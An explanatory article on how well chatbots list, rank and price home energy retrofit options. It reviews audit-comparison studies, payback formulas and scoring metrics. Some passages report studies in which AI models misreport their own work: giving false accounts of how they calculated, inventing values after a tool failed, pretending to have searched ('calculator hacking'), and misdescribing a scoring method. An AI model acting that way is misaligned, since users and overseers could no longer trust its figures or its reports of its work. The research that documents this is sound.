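# How reliable general-purpose chatbots are for technical advice: listing options, ranking them and producing numbers

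## What does a chatbot do when it is asked for technical advice?

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from vast amounts of text and writes its answers piece by piece. Their developers do not train them specially for building physics, medicine or tax law, but people ask them about all three. In a typical case, the owner of a drafty house with high heating bills may ask which improvements are possible, which to make first, and how much they will cost and save.

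To the owner this is one conversation, but it contains separate tasks. One is listing possible retrofit measures, which are changes to an existing building that cut its energy use or emissions, such as attic insulation or a heat pump. Engineers call this stage scoping. They identify options and problems but don't choose an option yet. Much of a good list is the same from house to house. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, home energy assessors commonly recommend air sealing, insulation, duct sealing and more efficient heating, cooling and hot water equipment, among other measures. A chatbot can write most of that list knowing only that the building is an older house.

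Ranking means putting the options in order by a stated criterion, or choosing the best one. The result depends on the criterion, since the measure that cuts the most carbon dioxide may not be the one that pays for itself soonest. It also depends on the house and its climate. *Large Language Models for Building Energy Retrofit Decision-Making* (2025) points out that wall insulation helps a poorly insulated building a great deal but a moderately insulated one only a little, and that a reflective "cool roof" lowers cooling demand in a hot climate but can raise heating demand in a cold one.

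The narrowest task is producing a number for the owner's house, such as a cost, an annual saving or a payback period. That number depends on floor area, existing equipment, fuel prices and local labor rates, most of which the owner has not typed in and may not know.

### How a chatbot writes text and numbers

An LLM writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, given the text so far, and adds one. The model learns its own methods in training, and developers do not program the answers, so researchers have to look inside it to find out what those methods are. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, and found that when it wrote a rhyming couplet, candidate rhyme words were active internally before it began the second line. A model can therefore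 plan ahead even though it writes one step at a time.

Chatbots produce numbers by the same process. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum and computed its exact last digit in parallel, then combined the results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school, which was not the method they had observed inside the model. On a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so the missing trace suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model didn't do the calculation. A chatbot's account of how it calculated something is also generated text, and may not match what happened.

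A chatbot can produce a payback of "about nine years" for a heat pump in this way. The figure reflects the prices and savings that usually appear near such words in the training text, which covers many houses, years and regions, adjusted for any details the owner supplied. It may well be close, but even a correct figure is unsupported if no source, calculation or measurement would justify it. A hallucination, by contrast, is a false or invented statement that the model presents as fact.

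Many current models reason before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes models that learn to write a long internal chain of thought, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. This lets a model divide a cost by a saving step by step and check the result, but it doesn't supply missing facts about the user's house, such as the thickness of the attic insulation.

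Chatbots can also use tools. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) covered models that search the web and run programs in the Python language in the middle of their reasoning, and such tools are now ordinary. The model writes a request, separate software carries it out, and the model continues its answer with the result in view. What the result is worth depends on the tool:

- Running code makes the arithmetic right. If the model guesses a cost of $12,000 and a saving of $800 a year, the program will correctly return 15 years, and both inputs will still be guesses.
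- A search can find a published price or a typical saving, along with a page that the owner can open. The figure may come from another region or another year, and it describes someone else's house.
- An energy simulation, a physics-based calculation of a building's energy use, works from a description of the building itself. An everyday chatbot conversation does not normally include one, although researchers have built systems that turn a plain-language description into a simulation and run it.

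The owner often cannot tell which of these produced a figure, partly because the owner usually did not choose the method. The commercial models in *From Proof to Program* (2025), a study of tool use in mathematics, had built-in code interpreters and could run them without being told to. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that sends each question to a faster or a slower model, depending on how complex the question is and which tools it seems to need. A chatbot may display a notice that it ran a search or a program, but the notice does not show which numbers in the answer came from that search or program, and a guessed figure looks the same as a calculated one.

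A chatbot can make up a value even when it has visibly called a tool. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a tool that never returned anything usable. In one example, a user asks for an account balance and the tool sends back garbled characters under the status "ok". Instead of reporting the failure, the models sometimes supplied a value, mainly in cases like this one where the tool's reply carried no error message. The researchers designed the test to force the problem, so it does not show how often ordinary users meet it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) offers better evidence of that because it uses traffic from real users. It tracks "deceiving the user about tool use" as a category of misbehavior in ChatGPT and found that one form, "calculator hacking", is rare. In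 this form, a model uses its web browser as a calculator and then behaves as if it had searched.

### How people normally decide on a retrofit

Without a chatbot, a retrofit decision starts with scoping, followed by an energy audit, a simulation for larger projects, contractors' quotations and finally the investment. Each stage adds facts about the building.

At the scoping stage, the owner knows the age, size and location of the house, roughly how much the bills are, and which rooms are cold. This is enough to list candidates and to see whether the house uses more energy than its neighbors.

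The audit adds measurements. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, a home assessor goes room by room, recording wall area, windows and insulation levels, and studies past utility bills. The assessor also asks about thermostat settings, how many people live there and whether anyone is home during working hours. Many assessments include an infrared camera scan and a blower door test, which uses a powerful fan in the doorway to measure how much air the house leaks. In the version that ENERGY STAR's *Home Performance Assessment* sets out for a US government efficiency program, the assessment produces a prioritized list based on health and safety, comfort, and overall costs and benefits.

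Auditors therefore consider more than energy savings when they decide the order of the work. PNNL, a US national laboratory, advises checking first for leaks, hazardous materials and safety problems such as obsolete knob-and-tube wiring. If the attic contains this wiring, the owner may have to deal with it before adding insulation. A chatbot given only the age and location of the house has no way to determine whether the wiring is there.

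A simulation requires much more detail. EnergyPlus, a program widely used by engineers and researchers, calculates how heat and moisture flow through each zone of a building over time. It needs the building's geometry and materials, the heat from people and appliances, the heating and cooling systems, and weather data. ResStock, a US dataset of representative homes, describes each home with 389 parameters. Owners usually choose the level of detail according to how much money is at stake. The *Technical FAQ* of ASHRAE, an engineering society, lists successive audit levels for commercial buildings: a walk-through survey, an energy survey and analysis, and a detailed analysis of capital-intensive modifications. Retrofit Magazine calls the lightest a quick and inexpensive scoping study. It says the most thorough usually centers on a computer simulation of the whole building, because an owner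 about to commit a large sum wants firmer estimates of cost and performance. The ASHRAE standard behind these levels does not apply to single-family houses, whose owners often go from assessment to contractor in fewer steps.

Quotations give the owner a price for this job in this house this year, instead of a typical price. The owner can then compare that price with the expected saving, allow for any grant or loan, and decide whether to go ahead. A careful contractor tests the house again after the work is done.

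Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Catalyzing Informed Residential Energy Retrofit Decisions via Domain-Specific LLM* that the time and cost of an on-site assessment keep most homeowners from getting expert analysis. Homeowners rely instead on neighbors' experiences, on what the current incentive scheme covers, and on contractors who may favor their standard offerings. A chatbot is an obvious alternative because it costs little and accepts a plain description of the house. But an owner who asks it for a cost and a payback period is asking for the results of an assessment with only the information available before one.

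### Calculating a payback period

A payback period is the number of years until savings on energy bills equal the cost of a measure. In its simplest form:

simple payback = cost ÷ annual saving

*Life Cycle Costing Manual for the Federal Energy Management Program* (Kneifel and Webb, 2025) gives the example of an office building in Washington, DC, where an efficient heating and cooling system costs $27,000 more than a conventional one. Each year the efficient system saves $6,000 of electricity but needs $1,000 more in upkeep, so it saves a net $5,000. The simple payback is 27,000 ÷ 5,000, or 5.4 years.

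This treats a dollar saved in year six as equal to a dollar spent today. Discounted payback corrects for that by shrinking each future saving at a yearly discount rate, d. If I is the initial cost and S₁, S₂ and so on are the savings in each year, the discounted payback is the smallest number of years n for which

S₁/(1 + d) + S₂/(1 + d)² + … + Sₙ/(1 + d)ⁿ ≥ I

At a discount rate of 3%, six years of $5,000 savings are worth $27,086 today, so the system pays for itself in year 6 with $86 to spare. Kneifel and Webb also apply government projections that electricity prices will be 3 to 5% below their starting level over those years, which moves the discounted payback to year 7. The formula is easy, and any chatbot with a code tool can apply it correctly. Getting the inputs right is harder, and a change of a few percent in the energy price can shift the answer by a year.

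The manual recommends payback only as a rough screen for projects that are clearly worthwhile. Payback ignores everything that happens after the payback date, so a device that pays for itself in three years and fails in the fifth looks better than insulation that takes eight years and lasts for forty. Kneifel and Webb therefore advise against using it to rank projects or choose between competing designs. *Large Language Models for Building Energy Retrofit Decision-Making* still uses simple payback to rank options in its test of chatbots, and Shu and colleagues use discounted payback in theirs. A chatbot that does well on such a test has ranked the options by payback, which does not always put the best investments first.

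### How studies score the answers

To score a chatbot, a study needs a reference answer, which it treats as correct. This may come from a simulation, an auditor who visited the building or a panel of experts. If an auditor names air sealing as the best first step for a house, that becomes the reference answer, and any mistake by the auditor makes the score wrong too.

For ranking, many studies report top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the chatbot's choice is among the k best options in the reference answer. If the reference order begins with A, B and C, and the chatbot picks B, that counts as a miss for top-1 accuracy and a hit for top-3.

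Such a score means little without the chance level, which is the score that random guessing would get on the same test. With ten options, a random pick is the best one 10% of the time and among the best five 50% of the time, so a top-5 accuracy of 50% would be no better than guessing.

Lists should be scored on both precision and recall. Precision is the share of proposed items that are right, and recall is the share of right items that the chatbot proposed. If an auditor recommends eight measures and the chatbot lists ten, six of which are on the auditor's list, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. A chatbot can raise its recall by writing a longer list, but this usually lowers its precision, so either score alone can make the chatbot look better than it is.

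## How well do chatbots list the options at the start of a project?

General-purpose chatbots are better at listing options than at ranking them or producing numbers. Given a few facts about a building, they name most of the kinds of measure that an energy auditor would recommend, along with many that the auditor would not. The evidence comes mainly from two studies. One asked ChatGPT about the same house 60 times, and the other used more than 10,000 New York energy audits to test eight LLMs.

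### Sixty answers about one house

In *Can ChatGPT AI Replace or Contribute to Experts’ Diagnosis for Renovation Measures*, Hidalgo-Betanzos, Prol-Godoy and colleagues (2025) gave the free version of ChatGPT three prompts about a wooden terraced house in Oslo that other researchers had already studied in detail. They ran each prompt ten times in July 2023 and ten times in December 2024.

The first prompt gave facts that an owner might know, such as the location, the year of construction (1997), the floor areas, the electric panel heaters and a guess of 20 cm of insulation. It asked ChatGPT to suggest passive measures (changes to the building itself that reduce the need for heating, such as insulation or better windows), group them by level of ambition, and give reasons and references. The second prompt repeated the request and added U-values, which measure how quickly heat passes through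 a wall, roof or window. The third named seven measures and asked ChatGPT to assess them by life cycle cost, the total cost of buying and running a measure over its whole life.

| Prompt | Year | Average number of measures | Fewest and most | Answers with a grade of Medium or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 2023 | 9.7 | 6–17 | 4 of 10 |
| Basic facts | 2024 | 10.5 | 10–12 | 3 of 10 |
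| With U-values | 2023 | 7.8 | 6–10 | 10 of 10 |
| With U-values | 2024 | 12.2 | 9–16 | 3 of 10 |
| With life cycle cost | 2023 | 8.2 | 7–13 | 4 of 10 |
| With life cycle cost | 2024 | 11.4 | 7–17 | 4 of 10 |

The first prompt is the best guide to what an ordinary owner would get. In 2023 the same wording produced six measures in one run and 17 in another, but by late 2024 every run produced between 10 and 12. The third prompt is a weaker test of listing, because the user had already supplied seven of the measures. Its 2023 average is also uncertain, because the paper gives 8.2 in the text and 9.0 in the table. The higher figure is the average of the nine runs that ChatGPT completed. In the tenth, ChatGPT asked for energy prices, lifespans and maintenance costs before it would go on.

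A longer list may not contain more options. One of the 2024 answers, which the paper reprints in full, has ten entries, but four are versions of adding insulation: in accessible places, in the walls and roof, in every part of the building, and on the outside under new cladding. The request for several levels of ambition partly explains this repetition.

The researchers also graded each answer on a five-step scale:

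- **Low:** general recommendations that miss important aspects.
- **Low–Medium:** general recommendations that include both passive and active solutions (active ones are equipment such as heat pumps).
- **Medium:** general recommendations with a few numbers or descriptions that fit the case.
- **Medium–High:** detailed recommendations that reflect some features of the building and its location.
- **High:** detailed and comprehensive answers that fit most features of the building and its location.

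This scale mostly measures how well an answer fits the house. A list could include every suitable measure and still get a Low–Medium if it would read the same for a house somewhere else, such as Bergen. Low–Medium was the most common grade for the basic prompt in both years, and the tables show no High for any prompt.

Hidalgo-Betanzos and colleagues conclude that quality improved significantly between 2023 and 2024, but their grades don't support this. For the first two prompts, the grades fell. For the third, every run has the same grade, type of assessment and references in both years, which looks like a copying error. The paper also reprints one 2024 answer, which includes a payback calculation for each measure, as an example of high quality, but the table lists that run as purely qualitative and Low–Medium. The evidence for an improvement is therefore the researchers' description and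 a few sample answers.

The shift toward numbers is clearer, at least for the first two prompts. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of answers containing figures rose from one in ten to all ten for the basic prompt, and from six to ten for the prompt with U-values. Adding figures does not in itself improve a list, though it may make the list more persuasive.

Answers to the basic prompt also cited more sources, with an average of between four and five in 2023 and about eight in 2024. In 2023 some answers cited none until the researchers asked again. Most of the sources were general guides or the websites of public institutions, and few were studies with results that applied to this house. A general guide to insulation can help an owner understand a suggestion but can't confirm that it suits the house. The researchers did not check every reference, but all those they checked were real.

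The study has serious limits because it covers one house and the researchers graded the answers themselves. They left a one-by-one comparison of ChatGPT's measures with those in the earlier expert study for future work, so precision and recall can't be calculated from their results. They consider the first answer better than an ordinary internet search because it gives a non-expert a broad view within minutes, which is plausible, but they did not run a search for comparison. A quick check with Google's Gemini in November 2024 gave similar results, with 7, 10 and 5 measures for the three prompts.

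### Scoring the lists against auditors' recommendations

Curcio (2026), in *Retrieval over Reasoning*, provides the missing scores, but for a different kind of building. New York City's Local Law 87 requires owners of large buildings to commission energy audits. Curcio sorted the measures recommended in 10,422 of these audit records into 19 categories and used the auditor's categories for each building as the reference answer. A model had to name the same set of categories as the auditor, however many there were.

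The main score was micro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A list with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75% has an F1 of 0.67. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model can't get a good score just by listing everything. "Micro" means that Curcio counts the right, wrong and missing items across all buildings and categories and calculates one score from the totals. Common categories therefore affect the result more than rare ones.

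The eight LLMs came from four providers. Curcio tested each in four ways, combining retrieval or no retrieval with explicit reasoning or none. Retrieval means finding relevant records and giving them to the model along with the question. Here, a program of only fifteen lines did this with a nearest-neighbor search, which looks for the records most similar to the building in question.

All the models recommended too many measures, with high recall and low precision. Retrieval raised micro-F1 by 0.11 to 0.20 for every model, mostly by improving precision. This is probably because an LLM without retrieval relies on what people recommend for buildings in general, and the retrieved records add what auditors recommend for similar buildings.

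Explicit reasoning barely changed micro-F1 (by between −0.018 and +0.010) and cost up to 8.4 times as much. The models seem to have lacked facts about the building and local practice, which reasoning can't supply.

Because retrieval mattered so much, a cheap model could perform about as well as an expensive one. An open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) with 70 billion parameters reached 0.511 with retrieval. This was comparable to the score of a leading commercial model that cost about ten times as much. At $0.00032 per building, the open-weight model could process all 10,422 records for just over $3.

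Gradient-boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method for tables of data, still did better, scoring 0.571 after training on the audit records. An earlier model of this kind had a reported accuracy of only 25.9%, but it had to assign a single category to each building. Auditors often recommend several measures, so a single-category test counts sensible alternatives as mistakes. The two figures are also different kinds of score, so the gap between them doesn't show a gain in skill.

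None of these scores is high. A model would get 0.571 if, for example, 57% of its suggestions were on the auditor's list and it found 57% of what the auditor recommended. The size of the gains implies that the cheap LLM scored between about 0.31 and 0.40 without retrieval. That range is closer to what an owner gets from an everyday chatbot, which does not normally have access to thousands of local audits.

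How good such a score is depends on how many categories auditors usually recommend. A program that ticked all 19 categories for every building would score 0.42 if auditors recommended five on average, and 0.27 if they recommended three. By this measure, an LLM without retrieval may therefore do little better than a program that uses no information about the building.

A first list should have high recall, even at low precision, because including unsuitable options is better than leaving out good ones. *SARA* (2026), which describes a tool for auditors of sustainability reports, also favors recall, on the grounds that a missed passage is worse for the auditor than a false match that is easy to dismiss. An owner can likewise cross out solar panels for a shaded roof, but is unlikely to think of an option that the list left out.

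### How far do auditors agree with one another?

In scoring, Curcio treated the auditor's list as correct. According to New York City's *Local Law 87 Annual Report FY 2017*, the law requires an audit to identify at least "all reasonable measures" that would reduce energy use or operating costs. The auditor partly decides what counts as reasonable. *New Auditing Standard* (2019), a set of slides on a change to the city's audit rules, called the industry largely unregulated and said that audits "vary greatly in scope, rigor and quality".

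The most direct test of agreement is the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Green Deal Assessment Mystery Shopping Research* (2014). The Green Deal was a British government scheme that lent people money for energy improvements, to be repaid from the savings. Householders posed as ordinary customers and each booked four assessors. The research team sent a fifth assessor, as a reference, to each of the 29 homes with complete data.

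The five assessors did not all produce the same list for any of the 29 homes. In one home, the first assessor talked through the options with the occupant and recommended only loft insulation. The second and third recommended three and four measures, and neither included loft insulation. The fourth recommended eight. If the first assessor's list were the reference answer, the second and third would both have an F1 of zero.

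The assessors disagreed partly because they recorded different facts about the same home. The highest and lowest floor areas recorded for a home differed by 13.7% on average. All four assessors gave the roof the same efficiency rating in only six homes, partly because some of them never went into the loft. They also disagreed about what a recommendation was. Some listed only the measures they thought right for the house and its occupant, while others listed as many as possible and left the occupant to choose. The second group behaved much like the LLMs in Curcio's test.

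Assessors agreed more when they could observe what they were assessing. At least four of the five recommended loft insulation in seven homes, and the Department of Energy and Climate Change put the probability of that happening by chance at under 1%. At least four recommended floor insulation in four homes, which had a 28% probability of happening by chance. Assessors can measure loft insulation, but the assessments recorded no comparable observation of the floor.

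The homes belonged to volunteers, and the researchers warn against applying the figures to British housing as a whole. The visits weren't fully independent either, because occupants learned from the earlier ones and some may have told later assessors to leave out solar panels. Jenkins, Simpson and Peacock (2017), in *Investigating the consistency and quality of EPC ratings and assessments*, analyzed the same homes and found similar problems elsewhere. In an Italian exercise, 162 trainee assessors rated the same detached house, and 72% gave it the energy rating the organizers considered correct.

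Green Building Advisor's *Study Finds Huge Variation in California HERS Rating Results* describes six professional raters whose scores for one small house varied by 48%. Another house had about an inch of attic insulation, and three of the six raters reported roughly three times its real insulating value. Which?, a British consumer organization, says its second investigation of home energy assessments, in 2026, raised concerns similar to its first.

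This disagreement limits how high any model can score. If two auditors would write different lists for the same New York building, even a perfect adviser could not match the first auditor's list every time. Another auditor may have recommended some of the LLMs' extra suggestions, but probably not all of them, because precision improved when the models saw records from similar buildings. To separate bad suggestions from reasonable differences of opinion, researchers would need several independent audits of each building, as in the British study. The British figures can't be applied directly to Curcio's data, because Curcio's 19 categories are broader than the individual measures on a Green Deal list, so auditors should agree on them more often.

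An auditor's list is also only a prediction of what will work. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review, notes that studies of LLM advice on retrofits rarely check the recommendations against actual energy results or what owners decided.

### What the lists leave out, and whether everyone gets the same one

High recall in Curcio's test doesn't show that the LLMs named the right measure within each category. In the Oslo study, two of the ten answers to the basic prompt in 2024 got the lowest grade, which meant they missed important aspects, but the paper doesn't specify which ones.

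Chatbots sometimes omit options because of how the question is worded. Hidalgo-Betanzos and colleagues observed that ChatGPT concentrated on passive measures and proposed far fewer active ones, but every prompt had asked for passive measures. The house had electric panel heaters, so a heat pump was an obvious candidate, yet ChatGPT might not have mentioned one to an owner who copied the prompt. ChatGPT did not follow the restriction consistently. The answer that the paper reprints as high quality added solar panels and a heat pump to the seven measures in the prompt.

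Other gaps come from details of the building that the chatbot isn't told. One British assessor told the occupant that cavity wall insulation was unsuitable because the damp-proof course, the layer that stops moisture rising through a wall, was too low. Few owners would think to mention this to a chatbot. Even so, the final report recommended cavity wall insulation. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that a full energy audit may be unnecessary for cheap and well-understood measures such as loft insulation, and that a visit could focus on practical matters such as the space in the loft or the type of wall cavity. Such a visit would show which of a chatbot's standard suggestions are unsuitable for the building.

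It is less certain whether different users get much the same list. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models repeat themselves and one another. In its best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and nearly all the answers seemed to compare time to either a river or a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found a different pattern. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers, and many other metaphors appeared less often. Much of that variety came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

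They also questioned how the original study measured sameness. It counted two answers as convergent if their similarity score was above a fixed threshold. But 20 to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also passed that threshold, because both texts answered the same question. Some real repetition remained after allowing for this. Neither team asked people to write metaphors under the same conditions, so it is unknown how this repetition compares with that of humans.

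Some sameness in retrofit advice is desirable, since owners of identical houses on the same street should get similar lists. It becomes a problem when a damp stone cottage and a modern apartment get the same list. Curcio's results suggest that this happens to some extent, because the models named too many measures until they saw records from comparable buildings. The Oslo study used one house and fixed wording, so it can't show whether lists vary enough between buildings. It does show that the format became more uniform, as answers to the basic prompt had between three and five levels of ambition in 2023 and all had exactly three in 2024.

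Users can reduce repetition by changing the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this reliably made answers more varied. Their test concerned metaphors, but an owner could try the same approach by asking for less common measures after the first list, or for reasons why each suggestion might not suit the house.

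## How well do chatbots put options in order of importance?

Chatbots rank options less reliably than they list them. The evidence here concerns rankings that depend on judgment rather than calculation, so the chatbot's order is compared with expert opinion. Rankings by a measurable criterion, such as payback, can be tested differently, as in the test on 400 houses in *Large Language Models for Building Energy Retrofit Decision-Making*. Experts also disagree about importance, so a chatbot can differ from a panel without being wrong, but it is harder to excuse a ranking that changes when the user shuffles the list.

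### Ranking the obstacles to a retrofit

In *Can large language models replace human experts?*, Chen, Darko and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about the obstacles to energy retrofits, such as a long payback period or a lack of government incentives. They compared the answers with those of human experts by measuring similarity in meaning and correlation between the texts. The chatbots identified the obstacles well but ranked them less reliably. The researchers found no significant differences between the chatbots, even when they included more advanced versions.

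The wording of the prompt made more difference. Telling the chatbots to reason step by step improved how they ranked obstacles but not how they identified them. This fits Curcio's finding that explicit reasoning barely changed lists of retrofit measures. A model can recall common obstacles without comparing them, but it has to compare them to rank them. Adding knowledge of the field to the prompt also improved the answers significantly. Telling the chatbot to answer as an expert had notable limitations.

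Scoring a list by similarity in meaning is lenient. It rightly treats "high upfront cost" and "lack of capital" as nearly the same item, but it can also rate two different obstacles to the same project as similar. The good result for identifying obstacles may therefore be slightly too high.

Chen and colleagues explain the weaker ranking by a lack of tacit knowledge, which is what people learn from experience and seldom write down. A contractor may know, for example, which permit usually holds up a job in a particular city. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Challenges to energy retrofitting of existing office buildings in high-rise high-density cities* (2024), gives an idea of what experience adds. They collected 49 potential challenges from the literature, then narrowed them to 23 through 24 interviews that drew on 36 real retrofits in Hong Kong. In a Delphi survey, which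 questions experts in several rounds, the experts ranked regulatory challenges first and financial ones second. A chatbot that had learned from the same literature could probably name most of the 49, but would have little basis for choosing the 23 or ranking them.

Tacit knowledge is probably only part of the explanation. If adding written knowledge to the prompt improved the answers, the chatbots lacked some knowledge that people can write down. Step-by-step reasoning adds no knowledge, so some of the ranking errors must have come from poor use of what the models already had. Location also matters, since the Hong Kong experts complained of a lack of government incentives, a problem that would rank lower in a city with generous grants. A more direct test would be to collect experts' written reasons for their order, give them to a chatbot and measure how much of the gap remained.

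Step-by-step prompting has also had mixed results. *One for All* (Wang, Zhang and Mu, 2025) tested how well models from 2024 and earlier graded suppliers, customer satisfaction and air quality on several criteria. The commercial models agreed with the reference grades about 60% of the time with plain prompts, and about 70% with step-by-step prompts or worked examples. Using both was not always better than using one. Claude 3 Sonnet's F1 score for suppliers was 0.52 with a plain prompt, 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.72 with examples, but only 0.62 with both. These models are now obsolete, and many current ones reason before they answer without a special prompt.

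### Weighing criteria for a solar plant

The best result for chatbots comes from a study of where to build solar power plants. The study used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), in which a person compares criteria two at a time and estimates how many times more important one is than the other. Suppose a homeowner considers cost twice as important as comfort, and comfort three times as important as carbon emissions. Cost should then be six times as important as emissions, which gives weights of 60% for cost, 30% for comfort and 10% for emissions.

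Real answers rarely fit together so neatly. AHP measures the misfit with a consistency ratio, CR:

CR = (λ − n) ÷ ((n − 1) × RI)

Here n is the number of criteria and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of comparisons, which equals n when the answers fit perfectly. RI is the average misfit of tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three criteria. If the homeowner says cost is four times as important as carbon, instead of six, the ratio is about 0.02, but it rises to 0.32 if they say the two are equally important. Analysts usually want a ratio of no more than 0.1. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Doc2AHP* that LLMs often produce inconsistent comparisons when simply asked for them.

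*Large language models as virtual experts?* (Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues, 2026) compared the AHP weights that six LLMs and ten experts from the region gave to 14 criteria, covering the solar resource, terrain, environmental constraints and connections to infrastructure. With the best set-up, the LLM weights correlated with the experts' consensus at r = 0.838, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The researchers describe this as approaching the usual level of agreement between experts.

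This is strong evidence that an LLM can sometimes judge importance much as experts do. The exact figure is less certain, because 0.838 is the best result from several models and prompts. There were also only 14 criteria, so a standard calculation gives a wide margin of error, from roughly 0.55 to 0.95.

Matching a consensus is also easier than matching one expert, because averaging removes many individual quirks. If every pair of experts had a correlation of 0.73, an eleventh expert would have a correlation of about 0.84 with the average of the other ten. A model that has a correlation of 0.84 with the panel's average may therefore have a correlation of only about 0.73 with a typical member.

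The LLMs also systematically gave too little weight to terrain and too much to infrastructure connections. A developer who used their weights could favor a steep site near a power line over a flatter one farther away. Asking the same model again would not reveal this bias, because it would appear in every run. Memduhoğlu and colleagues also found that some models gave much more stable answers than others. They present their work as a way to study AI decisions and do not propose replacing experts where the stakes are high.

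Their best prompts asked the model to play a panel of experts. These did better than step-by-step prompts and prompts with minimal context, whereas Chen and colleagues had found role prompts of limited use. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the best of three kinds of prompt can still have limitations. There are also several plausible reasons for a real difference:

- The reference answer for the solar plants was the consensus of a panel, so a prompt that asks for a panel's view matches the target closely.
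- A detailed role can bring knowledge of the field into the prompt, which helped in the retrofit study too. The bare instruction to be an expert adds very little.
- Weighting a fixed list of 14 criteria is a narrower task than naming the obstacles to a retrofit and ordering them.

Separating these explanations would require the same role prompts on both tasks.

### Choosing a car by agreed rules

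A panel's consensus is a reasonable target for a solar plant, but homeowners and car buyers have their own preferences. Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether chatbots could apply such preferences throughout a decision. The paper expands an October 2025 conference report, *Utilizing Large Language Models for Supporting Multi-Criteria Decision Modelling Method DEX*. In June 2025, the researchers played a buyer in Slovenia with up to €35,000 to spend on an electric car, in parallel sessions with ChatGPT (o3) and DeepSeek-V3.

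They used a method called DEX, which arranges criteria in a tree and combines them with if-then rules instead of numerical weights. A rule might be that a car with poor safety is a poor choice at any price.

| Stage | What the chatbots did well | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Collect criteria | Wrote long, organized lists in about a minute | The user still had to check them |
| Define scales | Suggested sensible levels for price and other criteria | At first needed instruction in how DEX scales work |
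| Build the tree | Matched the best university students | DeepSeek's tree was weaker and needed more guidance |
| Write the rules | Produced valid tables of rules | The preferences were general, and the tables could change later |
| Find the cars | Listed five real cars with prices and subsidies | Data was often out of date |
| Score the cars | Gave a clear summary for each car | ChatGPT did not follow the agreed rules |
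| Explain the scores | Described the method in plain terms | The description revealed a different method |
| Explore changes | Gave mostly correct and informative answers | Sometimes used the wrong method or made errors |

The researchers considered the list of criteria the most important contribution of LLMs to this kind of work, and thought it could save days or even weeks. DeepSeek's list had eight groups of criteria, including winter range, the local service network and resale value.

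The problems began with the rules, which ChatGPT wrote as tables. Its table for purchase cost combined the price after subsidy with the registration fee. For example, a price of €25,000–30,000 and a fee of 1% gave a "low" cost. Bohanec and colleagues call this table complete, but it left out the tree's fifth price band, above €35,000. The omission was harmless for this buyer's budget. The full model needed 20 such tables, and the researchers found that chatbots could not reliably keep so many unchanged through a conversation.

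ChatGPT then rated four cars "good" and the Fiat 500e "adequate", with the MG 4 first and the Citroën ë-C4 second. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it gave a description that may be inaccurate. It said it had used three tables of rules and then switched to a weighted average, scoring excellent, good, adequate and poor as 4, 3, 2 and 1. It gave the weights as 40% for cost, 40% for capability and 20% for responsibility, which covered safety and sustainability, but called them "simple equal weights".

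The switch can change a result. Suppose a car scores 3 (good) on cost and capability but 1 (poor) on responsibility. The weighted average is (0.4 × 3) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.2 × 1) = 2.6, which rounds to 3, or "good". But a buyer whose rules exclude cars with poor responsibility would reject it. The average lets a low price make up for poor safety, which the rule is meant to prevent.

The ratings for the top two cars also look odd. After the subsidy, the MG cost €24,290 and the Citroën €24,700, so both were in the cheapest band. But ChatGPT rated the MG's purchase cost "low" and the Citroën's "very low". Under the agreed table, these ratings could be right only if the MG had a higher registration fee.

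In another session, ChatGPT wrote out a weighted sum of six scores and miscalculated it as 3.15. The scores were 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2, and their weights were 20%, 25%, 15%, 20%, 15% and 5%. Multiplying each score by its weight gives 0.6, 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 3.2. The error of 0.05 would put this option behind a rival that scored 3.17. A code tool would prevent this mistake, but it would not correct a wrong formula. Bohanec and colleagues therefore recommend handing the rules and the scoring to specialized decision software.

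Even a chatbot that followed its rules perfectly might apply the wrong preferences. The rules it suggests are generalized from many sources in its training text and may not suit any particular person. Two owners of identical houses could reasonably want different work done first if one plans to sell in three years and the other has a child with asthma. The researchers were able to correct the chatbots with instructions, for example to give one criterion more weight or to rule out any option above a certain limit. But the user has to notice that a preference is wrong, and then keep checking that the chatbot still applies the correction.

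The study is exploratory. The researchers judged the answers themselves and did not repeat the prompts systematically, though they also drew on six months of using chatbots for other problems. They found chatbots much better suited to everyday choices, such as a new phone, where the buyer wants approximate advice and doesn't care about the method. Choosing between two similar attic insulation products is that kind of decision, unlike deciding whether to spend $30,000 on walls or on a heat pump.

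### Changing the order of the list

A homeowner who asks a chatbot to rank six measures has to type them in some order, and that order should not affect the answer. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) sets out a simple test: give the model the same options several times in shuffled order and compare the rankings. The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau:

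τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated rankings have a tau of about 0.

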